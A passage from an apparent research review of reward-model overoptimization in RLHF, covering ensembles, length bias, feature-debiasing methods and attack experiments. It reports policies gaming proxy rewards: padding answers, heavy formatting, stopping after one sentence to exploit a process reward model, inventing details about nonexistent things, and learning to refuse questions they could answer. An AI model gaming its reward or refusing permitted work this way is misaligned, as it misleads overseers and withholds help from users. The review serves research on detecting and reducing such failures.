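Coste and colleagues also found that when PPO optimized the mean, the variance between the five scores almost tripled during training with correct labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. If member-specific noise were equally large everywhere, the variance would have stayed constant. Part of the growth may be harmless, because the scores of two models that rank responses identically but use slightly different scales also diverge as they rise. Still, the result is consistent with the policy moving toward responses about which the data provide little information.

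### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

All of those members started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the pretraining as well. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for every task and size.

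These reward models have similar accuracy on familiar data but often select different outputs under optimization. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Two models with different pretraining seeds selected the same best summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models that shared a pretraining seed.

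Eisenstein and colleagues used one of 25 reward models to pick the best of n summaries, then scored the winners with the others. At n = 64, the winners scored an average of 2.21 points above a random summary on the model used to pick them, 1.96 points above on models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points above on models from different pretraining runs. So about 11% of the apparent gain was specific to one fine-tuning run, another 13% was specific to the pretraining run, and 76% was common to all the models. The common part combines real improvement in quality with any error that all 25 models share.

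The common share was also 76% at n = 2, and it hardly varied in between. At the other sizes and in a dialogue task, it fell by two or three percentage points over the tested range. If the noise is normally distributed, the share should stay constant, because the expected score from a second model rises in proportion to the score from the first. If the models had extrapolated in increasingly different ways among the top responses, the share should have fallen faster. Under moderate best-of-n selection, the error specific to each model therefore looks much like regressional noise.

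Under reinforcement learning (PPO) with a weak KL penalty, by contrast, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses became less correlated as training continued, especially between models with different pretraining. This suggests extrapolation, but the correlation would also fall if the policy's responses to each prompt became more similar in quality, because smaller differences are harder to rank consistently.

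Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five reward models. In best-of-64 summarization with the largest reward models, the summary selected by a single reward model beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging models with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. The difference was larger under PPO. The table shows the final reward according to a larger reward model when the KL penalty was relaxed.

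| Reward used in training | Summarization, 770M models: penalty 0.03 → 0.01 | Dialogue, 220M models: penalty 0.05 → 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.03 → −0.35 |
| Mean over fine-tuning seeds | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.50 → 0.04 |
| Mean over pretraining seeds | 1.85 → 2.04 | 1.75 → 1.22 |

Both kinds of ensemble had five members and were trained on the same comparisons, so neither ensemble size nor preference data explains why varying the pretraining worked better. Some of the harmful error must come from chance differences in what the base model learned during pretraining. A fine-tuning ensemble can't average that error away, because every member inherits it from the same base model.

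Reward models built on different model families differ in more than their random seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to variants of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The study has no gold reward to show which model is wrong, but every member of an ensemble built from one family would share that family's leaning.

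### Errors that survive averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies trained against the pretraining ensemble still developed exaggerated habits, such as writing much longer summaries, as did policies trained against its individual members. They suggest that all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. The larger reward model used to evaluate the results was trained on the same comparisons and may share some of these errors. Evaluation with a general-purpose language model that was not trained on the comparisons showed more overoptimization under PPO.

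Measuring the shared error requires information from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Adding any property of responses to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish quality from an error that every member makes. Disagreement measures only the part of the error specific to each member. In the earlier example, the average variance between five members' scores would be 0.12 whether the shared error had a variance of 0.10 or of 10.

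A gold reward supplies the missing information, but if it has random errors of its own, subtracting it from every member's score makes those errors look like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that two gold rewards with unrelated errors would solve this problem, because neither gold reward's noise contributes to the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors.

They estimated that averaging four real reward models helps only about as much as averaging 1.5 models with unrelated errors. Their theorem implies that this estimate could be too low, because the gold reward was itself a learned model. A second experiment avoided that problem by using the correctness of answers to mathematics problems as the gold reward. Averaging five models rather than using one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to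 5.8, and clearly reduced the amount by which the score overstated quality. With 32 answers to choose from, selecting by the five-model average still gave a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, whereas perfect selection would have reached about 37%.

Panels of language models that judge answers directly have similar limits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on about 5% of items, whereas the expected number of such items would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.53 between product-labelling judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Mixing families therefore helps, but 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

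*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that shared error can cause overoptimization. Rentschler and Roberts trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator answered "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose and then collapsed while the reward kept increasing. Averaging the reward over four evaluators (the policy itself and three fixed models from other families) made it smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

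The policy found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted, although the averaging rule should have made this difficult. The rule averages logarithms, so one evaluator that assigns a probability of 0.01 while three assign 0.99 lowers the reward as much as if all four had assigned about 0.31. When Rentschler and Roberts instead gave a single evaluator the true answer for 10% of the prompts, accuracy remained stable. Even 1% prevented the collapse, so a little outside information helped more than three additional evaluators.

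Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, explain why shared errors may be particularly harmful in training. They taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a language model as the judge. A strict judge rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states. The models trained with it then refused most such questions, including new ones that they had answered correctly before training. Using a majority vote of five judges didn't help. The two models trained that way refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals they had known. The judges had largely the same blind spot. On one set of questions, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

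For comparison, Yue and Vance built a grader whose errors had no pattern. It accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, fixed in advance for each combination of question and answer. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, so the policy had learned to exploit individual errors. On new questions, it accepted 35–36%, about the same as the original rate. Errors with no pattern affected only the prompts used in training, while an error about a whole kind of question carried over to new ones. This applies to reinforcement learning but not to best-of-n, which uses the reward model to choose an answer to every new prompt and can select for its noise there too.

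### Noise or extrapolation?

The partial success of ensembles shows that errors specific to individual models contribute to overoptimization, but it doesn't favour regressional over extremal Goodhart. Models also extrapolate differently where the training data don't determine the answer, and averaging reduces that variation just as it reduces noise. The advantage of varying the pretraining seed is ambiguous in the same way, since different base models may make different random errors or extrapolate differently.

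Errors that remain however many models we average are easier to interpret, because they can't be noise that is independent between models. When the models share their training comparisons, the remaining errors may still include chance errors that all the models learned from those comparisons. This is less plausible for the crowd of evaluators and the five judges, because different organizations developed most of them. Their shared errors probably come from similar extrapolation or from reliance on the same misleading features, and averaging can't distinguish between these.

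If taking the lowest score works better than averaging, this suggests that the member-specific errors vary in size across responses or are heavy-tailed. Averaging should work better if the noise is normal and equally large for every response. In the earlier example, the error variance is about 0.13 for the average of five scores and about 0.17 for the lowest. But if the noise is larger for some responses, taking the lowest score penalizes those responses more, because the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations of the noise below the mean. Taking the lowest score also protects against a rare, huge error by a single model.

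Coste and colleagues found such an advantage with noisy labels, where only averaging led to a decline under best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Averaging led to a higher reward than taking the lowest score in nine of the 12 best-of-n ensembles they report, which cover two tasks, three model sizes and both kinds of seed. It also beat the median in all 12. The median resists extreme errors, so it should have done better if heavy-tailed errors had been the main problem.

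These results may differ because Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500 responses and Eisenstein and colleagues from at most 64. Errors specific to one ensemble member may be roughly equal across the responses that moderate selection reaches and much larger for rarer responses. Label noise and the much smaller reward models could also explain the difference, and no experiment has varied these factors separately.

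Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the average and the lowest score are the two ends of one scale. For scores $U_1, \dots, U_k$, the combined reward is

$$-\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-U_j/\beta}\right)$$

The formula approaches the average when $\beta$ is large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is close to zero. For example, if four models give a response 2 points and a fifth gives it −1, the average is 1.4, the lowest score is −1, and the formula with $\beta = 1$ gives about 0.43. A smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to the lowest scores, which is useful if at least one model gives a bad response a low score. If all five give it 2 points, the result is 2 for every value of $\beta$.

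## Feature-level studies: rewards for properties that do not cause quality

Averaging reward models can't remove an error they all learn from the same data. A feature such as length can produce such an error if it correlates with quality in the training comparisons but doesn't cause it. This is causal Goodhart. The most direct way to look for it is to change one feature of an answer, hold the content fixed, and measure how the score changes.

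### How length gets a positive weight

Suppose that well-informed answers are both better and longer. Let $K$ be how well informed an answer is and $L$ its length. With arrows for causes, the diagram is

$$V \;\leftarrow\; K \;\rightarrow\; L \;\rightarrow\; U$$

Knowledge raises both the gold reward $V$ and the answer's length $L$. Length also raises the proxy reward $U$, because the reward model has learned to use it. Length has no causal effect on $V$, so making an answer longer raises $U$ without making the answer better.

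For a numerical example, let $K$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $V = K$. Length is $K$ plus an independent amount of wordiness, also with variance 1. The reward model sees the exact length but gets only an imperfect reading of the content, $C$, which is $K$ plus an independent error with variance 1. With unlimited comparisons, its best estimate of quality is

$$U = E[V \mid C, L] = \frac{C + L}{3}$$

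The two weights are equal because $C$ and $L$ are equally informative about $K$. Length gets weight only because the reading of the content is noisy, as in the earlier simulation with user engagement. The table shows the average effect of different changes to the answers.

| Change | Length | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 from the starting policy | +4.0 | +2.6 | +2.6 |
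| Every answer one unit better informed, and longer as a result | +1.0 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Every answer padded by four units | +4.0 | +1.3 | 0 |

Selecting long answers and padding answers add the same amount of length, but only selection raises quality, because the starting policy's long answers are usually well informed. This supports Manheim and Garrabrant's rule that causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Rewarding a property that correlates with quality but does not cause it is therefore a poor explanation for the declines that Gao and colleagues saw under best-of-n. The ideal KL-regularized policy would also gain quality, since it only reweights the starting policy's answers. But a real policy may be unable to become better informed, and then padding is the easiest way to gain reward.

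In this example, padding leaves the gold reward flat. If each unit of padding instead lowers quality by 0.1, the best weight on length falls only from 0.33 to 0.27. Four units of padding then raise the proxy reward by 1.1 and lower the gold reward by 0.4. The weight stays positive until each unit of padding lowers quality by 0.5, so even a reward model with unlimited data can reward a property that lowers quality.

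### What the gold-reward curve can't show

Gao and colleagues are right that causal Goodhart can produce the same gold-reward curve as regressional Goodhart. If training adds three units of padding for every unit of knowledge, the gold reward rises in a straight line at 0.6 times the rate of the proxy reward. Independent normal noise with two-thirds of the gold reward's variance gives the same line.

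We can distinguish the two explanations by changing the feature. In the example, adding one unit of padding to an ordinary answer raises its score by 0.33. If the error were unrelated to length, padding wouldn't change the score on average. Extrapolation can't explain the increase either, because about 16% of the starting policy's answers are already at least that wordy for the knowledge they contain.

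More comparisons from the same source would also distinguish noise from learning from a spurious weight on length. The noise would shrink, but the weight would settle at one-third instead of zero. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same argument for learning in general. A model fitted to one source of data converges to the best predictor for that source, even if that predictor uses spurious features, so the paper recommends training on several sources in which the spurious relation differs.

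Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, go further and say that neither more data nor a more complex model removes such errors. The example supports the claim about data but not the one about models. If a larger reward model measures the content with an error variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the weight on length falls from 0.33 to 0.08. An improvement from a larger reward model therefore doesn't rule out a causal error. Wang and colleagues have a somewhat different case in mind, in which people's choices are biased toward length, so a larger model would learn the bias more exactly.

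Comparing the optimized policy's own answers may not help either. If the policy pads every answer by four units, the padding cancels in every comparison and the weight stays at one-third. If the amount of padding varies a lot, say with a variance of 9, the weight falls to 0.05.

### How much of the reward gain came with length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in PPO came with longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (long answers to questions, compared by people), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogue). They then grouped answers by length in 20-token bins and measured how much the proxy reward rose within each bin. To calculate win rates, they used language models as simulated annotators to compare each policy with the starting one.

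| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| The same, with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Win rate, PPO on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, PPO on length alone without a KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
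| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came with longer answers. This figure is rough because the answers before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length, a problem that the runs with a stronger KL penalty partly address. Stack's answers were already close to the length limit, which left less to gain from length.

Even if only a small share of the gain appears within length groups, the rest may not be padding. In the example above, if every answer becomes one unit better informed and training adds no padding, only 25% of the proxy gain appears within length groups. The rest looks like an effect of length because better-informed answers are longer. A share near zero would mean that training had added about as much padding as knowledge. Singhal and colleagues' figures are therefore an upper limit on the role of length by itself, at least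 in a case like this one.

The policies trained on length alone did about as well as those trained on the learned reward, which suggests that the reward models contributed little beyond a preference for length. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting policy didn't help on WebGPT or RLCD, so its longer answers were apparently no better there. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive text and so led the policy to write more descriptively. Win rates were lower without the penalty, which fits this explanation, although the simulated annotators may have their own bias toward length.

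They also tried to remove the length correlation from the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each length difference. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The original reward model seems to have learned little besides length, though having less data after balancing may also have lowered accuracy. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the starting policy and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

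### Changing one feature at a time

Correlations like these overstate the effect of length on the score. In the example, an answer that is one unit longer has a proxy reward 0.5 points higher on average, but adding one unit of padding raises the reward by only 0.33. The other 0.17 comes from the better content of longer answers.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates a feature's effect on reward by having a language model rewrite each answer with only that feature changed. Rewriting also tends to fix typos and tidy the prose, which would distort a comparison with the original. So the model rewrites the answer a second time to restore the feature, and the reward model's scores for the two rewrites are compared. The side effects of rewriting cancel if they are the same whether the feature is being changed or restored, and if the reward model adds their effect to that of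 the feature.

Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score, but the ordinary comparison and the single rewrite both showed an effect that grew with the number of typos. With the double rewrite, the estimated effect stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, the double rewrite also showed a much smaller effect of length than the ordinary comparison did, and they conclude that "length bias" may be largely an artifact of how people measure it. One reward model designed to correct another's length bias had improved less than it appeared to, and may have started to penalize complexity.

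In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same rewriting method but also asked three people per pair which version they preferred. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs.

Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked the lists too. A reward model's strong preference for a feature is therefore not enough to show that the model is wrong.

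Some of these preferences seem to come from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time, but the answers also differed in other ways. The reward models still favoured jargon when little else differed, even though people often didn't. This matches the diagram's prediction and is the best direct evidence that real reward models make causal errors.

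Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a general benchmark stayed about the same. The study did not track gold reward while a policy optimized against these models, so it shows that the errors exist but not how much overoptimization they cause.

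### Reward models built to ignore misleading features

If these errors cause overoptimization, a reward model without them should produce better policies. Three methods try to build one:

- *Separate outputs.* Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs whose sum has to predict people's choices. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to. The policy is then optimized only against the second.
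- *A penalty on dependence.* Wang and colleagues sort responses into groups by a feature such as length and penalize differences between the groups' distributions of scores. A "conditional" version does this separately for preferred and rejected responses.
- *A factored representation.* Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's internal representation in two and compute the reward from one part. An added network tries to predict preferences from the other part, and training removes the information that lets it succeed.

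| Method | Comparison and size of effect | Gold reward followed during optimization? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | Rank correlation with length: 0.42 → 0.01. Accuracy: 70.1% → 69.2% | No; GPT-4 and people compared policies at equal length |
| Penalty on dependence | Prompts where all 50 sampled answers contained a planted flattering phrase: 93% → 20% | No; phrase counts, and win rates at different lengths |
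| Factored representation | Correct mathematics answers after PPO: 67.8% → 74.0% | Yes, as the share of correct answers |

#### Separate outputs

At all three lengths tested, eight students in the human study of *ODIN* preferred its policies to those trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. This suggests that ignoring length allowed training to improve content more.

Despite the near-zero correlation, the reward model still preferred the longer response in about 73% of test pairs, compared with about 78% for an ordinary reward model and 66% for the human labellers. The 73% figure follows from the model's accuracy, which was 82.4% on pairs where the labellers preferred the longer response and 45.4% on the others. Training measured the correlation on batches that mixed prompts, so the correlation may have vanished across prompts while much of the preference for length remained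 within each prompt.

A score can also be uncorrelated with length without ignoring it. In the example, such a score would have to penalize length with half the weight it gives to the content reading. Its correlation with quality would be 0.41, compared with 0.71 for a score based on content alone. *ODIN* lost little accuracy, which suggests that it didn't overcorrect nearly this much.

#### A penalty on dependence

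The basic penalty has the same problem. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward unaffected by length must be statistically independent of length. This is true in their diagram, but if knowledge causes both length and quality, even a perfect reward would correlate with length. The conditional version makes more allowance for this and produced the 20% in the table, while the basic version reached only 63%.

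The planted phrase was "Yes, you are right." In 80% of the training pairs it came before the preferred answer, and in the rest before the rejected one. The starting policy had been trained on the preferred answers, so it already tended to produce the phrase, and PPO did not cause all of the 93%. Still, the same starting policy behaved very differently after training with different rewards, which shows that a planted correlation in the preference data can determine what a policy does. In the length experiment, policies trained with the method had higher win rates than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

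#### A factored representation

Of the three results, only Yang and colleagues' includes a gold-reward curve. As PPO continued, the share of correct answers fell to varying degrees under three other reward models while their proxy rewards kept rising. Under the factored reward model, the share of correct answers tracked the proxy reward. The policy trained with that model answered 74.0% of the familiar kinds of problem correctly, compared with 72.5% for the best alternative and 66.9% before PPO.

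It is less clear that the improvement came from removing causal errors. The method receives no information about which features cause quality. It discourages the unused part of the representation from predicting preferences, so a spurious feature that does predict them could end up in the part that determines the reward, as length would in the numerical example.

A test with a planted prefix gives better evidence that the method reduces reliance on such features. In the training data, the words "Sure, here is the response:" came before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. On test data where the prefix was uninformative, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the factored one lost 1.7. But this test used dialogue, and the gold-reward curve is for mathematics. On the mathematics problems, the other reward models mostly gave *lower* scores to long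 answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the decline, but they didn't test that by correcting the length effect alone.

### Features found in overoptimized policies

All of these studies require someone to think of the feature in advance, except for the factored method, which doesn't identify what it removed. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start instead from the optimized policy's behavior. They train a new reward model to pick out the optimized policy's response from among several by the starting policy, which gives an estimate of what the optimized policy was rewarded for. When they knew the true reward, its rank correlation with the estimate was between 0.81 and 0.89.

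The method then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature adds or subtracts a specific amount of reward. Given a set of responses that are known to be bad but scored highly, the method flags the features that contribute much more reward in those responses than usual.

In a policy with a length problem, it flagged 22 features. A language model described the text that activated each one, and the features fell into four families:

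- verbose elaboration (8 features)
- restatement (6)
- unnecessary caveats (5)
- list-like padding (3)

"Length" therefore covered several habits. A penalty on the number of words would treat them all alike, and would also penalize useful detail.

Beigi and colleagues next retrained the policies without the flagged features' contribution to the reward, or with a penalty on it. In a separate experiment with a known gold reward, this changed the results as follows:

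| Reward used | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| Original proxy with a length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 |
| Flagged features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 |
| Flagged features penalized | 4.38 | 0.41 |

This experiment intervenes on features and measures the effect on gold reward, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. It shows that a limited set of features accounted for much of the overoptimization. But the method selects features that are prominent in bad responses, and noise, extrapolation or a spurious correlation in the training data could make a feature prominent there. Classifying the error as causal Goodhart would also require showing that the feature correlated with quality in the original comparisons. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the failure, so someone must already have noticed it.

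### Where causal turns into extremal

Many features do improve an answer up to a point. Suppose that adding relevant detail changes the gold reward by $0.6w - 0.05w^2$, where $w$ is the answer's length in hundreds of words, and that the training answers are spread evenly between 0 and 400 words. If the proxy reward is a straight line fitted to these answers, it rises by 0.4 points per hundred words. This is nearly right between 200 and 300 words, where the gold reward rises by 0.35. But the gold reward peaks at 600 words and falls back to zero by 1,200, while the proxy reward has reached about 4.9.

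That error is extremal, whereas in the padding example the reward model is wrong about the effect of length even at ordinary lengths. Gao and colleagues mention that optimized policies in other experiments wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better. Either kind of error could explain this.

A causal Goodhart error can also become extremal as optimization continues. A slightly padded answer resembles many in the training data. An answer padded by four units may still have an ordinary length if it contains very little else, but hardly any training answers were that long with so little content. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as leaving the range where the correlation exists. Here the policy leaves that range by producing an unusual combination of features, though no single feature has to be extreme.

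The padding test described earlier could locate the boundary if it lengthened answers in several steps. For example, a rewriting model could expand a 100-word answer to 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 words without adding information, and produce a second series that adds relevant detail. People and the reward model would score every version, and the length at which their scores start to differ would show whether the error is causal or extremal.

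The existing studies mostly compare two levels of a feature, which isn't enough to draw these curves. Reber and colleagues estimated separate effects for answers that originally had a feature and answers that lacked it, and found the two can differ substantially. For length, such a difference could mean that adding words changes the reward more for short answers than for long ones. But finding where the reward model goes wrong would also require human scores at each length.

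## Attack experiments: whether policies find adversarial examples

A rewriting experiment can only test features that someone has already thought of. Attack experiments search for any poor response that a reward model scores highly, which researchers call an adversarial example. Finding one is not enough to show that adversarial Goodhart explains overoptimization, because an attacker may find responses that a policy would never write. The policy must also learn to write such responses during ordinary training and, in the strong sense of "adversarial", must knowingly exploit the reward model.

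Adversarial examples exist. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found nonsense that leading reward models scored far above good answers, although the models scored random nonsense very low.

### Over-trained policies and purpose-built attackers

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared the responses found by ordinary training with those found by an attacker. They trained one policy in the usual way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They trained another policy as an attacker, rewarding it for responses that the target reward model scored highly but that were probably bad. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the response to an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

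In a gold-reward experiment with 8-billion-parameter proxies, the over-trained policy's responses to new prompts succeeded as attacks 7.6% of the time, while the attacker's responses succeeded every time. Bukharin and colleagues also used a stricter criterion, which required the proxy reward to be above the starting policy's average and the gold reward to be more than 1.96 standard deviations below that policy's average. By that criterion, the success rates were 1.3% for the over-trained policy and 100% for the attacker.

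They then attacked three public reward models and asked people to judge 50 responses for each method. For comparison, they included a simple attack that replaces words with synonyms.

| Reward model | Synonym replacement | Over-trained policy | Purpose-built attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

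The over-trained policies were hardly better at fooling the reward models than synonym replacement, given standard errors of about five or six percentage points. The attacker could submit the most promising of several attempts, but this explains little of the gap. Without filtering, it still met the stricter criterion 73% of the time in the gold-reward experiment.

The over-trained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting, while the attacker's responses were plainly defective, in a different way for each reward model. Some only repeated the prompt, some had nonsense in the middle of a long text, and some had no punctuation.

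The over-trained policies may have been overoptimized despite their low success rate. Overoptimization only requires the gold reward to stop rising, so a policy can be well past its peak and still write better answers than the starting policy, and none of those answers would count as a successful attack. The comparison suggests that the usual decline comes from many slightly overrated answers rather than a few absurd ones, at least up to three times the best training length.

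Bukharin and colleagues found that some attacks involving the Skywork model transferred weakly, and that none transferred between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because the attacker was designed to look for responses that a second reward model scored low. Ordinary training doesn't reward this, and its exploits seem to transfer better. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, for example, policies learned to write much longer summaries even when trained against the average of five reward models.

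### Why KL divergence puts some inputs out of reach

The difference makes sense given how unlikely the attacker's responses are under the starting policy. Suppose that the starting policy writes a certain kind of response with probability $p$, and the optimized policy writes it with probability $q$ but otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is then

$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

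If the optimized policy always writes that kind of response, this becomes $\log(1/p)$, which is 4.6 nats when $p$ is one in a hundred and 13.8 nats when $p$ is one in a million.

The relevant probability is that of a whole kind of answer, not of one exact text. Any particular long answer is extremely unlikely, even an ordinary one, but a policy can produce any of a vast number of ordinary answers. Heavy formatting is also a broad kind, because almost any answer can have too many headings. Nonsense that a reward model scores highly is a narrow kind because random nonsense doesn't work, so the policy would have to produce particular unlikely tokens one after another. If each has a probability of 1 in 100,000, producing fifty of them takes 576 nats.

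A KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to this divergence. Under the ideal policy for a penalty of strength $\beta$, a kind of response becomes common roughly when its score advantage exceeds $\beta \log(1/p)$. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used $\beta = 0.005$, with rewards measured in standard deviations. At that strength, the formatting habit needs an advantage of only 0.02 standard deviations. The fifty-token string needs 2.9, and the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by search would need 6.7.

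Some nonsense may score highly enough to outweigh even that penalty. But training can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. Each of Wang and colleagues' runs sampled about 307,000 responses, so it would essentially never have produced the fifty-token string by chance. A policy could reach that string only through intermediate versions that already raised the score.

KL divergence therefore favours exploits that are close to normal writing, but these can do just as much damage. A single harmless sentence can be an exploit if the reward model gives it the maximum score.

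### Training against process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. The Skywork model estimates the chance of eventual success, and the Qwen model detects wrong steps. The researchers first searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. Then they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy in the ordinary way on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the process reward as its only signal.

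| Process reward model | Deliberate search: average score on new problems | Ordinary training: score reached | Correct answers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.31 → 0.92 | Above 0.8 | 3–4% at most |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.29 → 0.25 | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

The search failed completely against the Qwen model, but ordinary training exploited that model faster and more thoroughly than it did the Skywork model. The policy learned to write one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," and then stop. A solution's reward was the score of its worst step, so adding steps could lower the reward but never raise it. The search had added text to solutions that already contained mistakes, whereas the policy could leave out the solution. Resistance to an attack is therefore poor evidence of resistance to training if the policy can make changes that the attack can't.

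The policy trained with the Skywork reward model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of its reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gained, or 43%. The other 57% came from something that survived rewording, but not from improved correctness, since accuracy stayed close to zero.

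When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the score from a larger Skywork model changed by only 0.02 on average. If ordinary rewording had similarly little effect on the smaller model's score, then training found unusual phrasing that affected it much more. That would fit extremal Goodhart, or adversarial Goodhart in the weak sense, better than a general preference for one style.

But the experiment is an extreme case, because the policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. With easier problems, real improvement would have competed with exploitation, and the gold reward might have risen at first.

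### What training finds in a preference reward model

Wang and colleagues' experiments are more typical. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models built on Qwen and Llama, and used two larger reward models for the gold reward. They compare the policy to a firm and the reward model to its regulator, and call the difference between proxy and gold reward "rent", which is the error $X$ in our notation.

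By the end of reinforcement learning, the gold reward had levelled off, and rising error accounted for 41% to 66% of the increase in proxy reward. This did not require strange text. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited heavy formatting, which accounted for 35% of the added error when a Qwen policy trained against the Qwen-based reward model. Formatting accounted for none of the added error under best-of-n selection from the starting policy, with up to 256 draws.

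The clearest differences appeared when Wang and colleagues asked the policies factual questions, and then asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

| Policy | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained with the Qwen-based reward model | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained with the Llama-based reward model | 67% | 17% |
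| Llama, before training | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained with the Qwen-based reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained with the Llama-based reward model | 98% | 30% |

The policies already invented details before training, so the Qwen-based reward model mostly reinforced this behavior. Policies trained against the Llama-based reward model changed much more. They avoided answering and typically explained how to look the answer up. Yet the two reward models were trained on the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate, at 79.8%.

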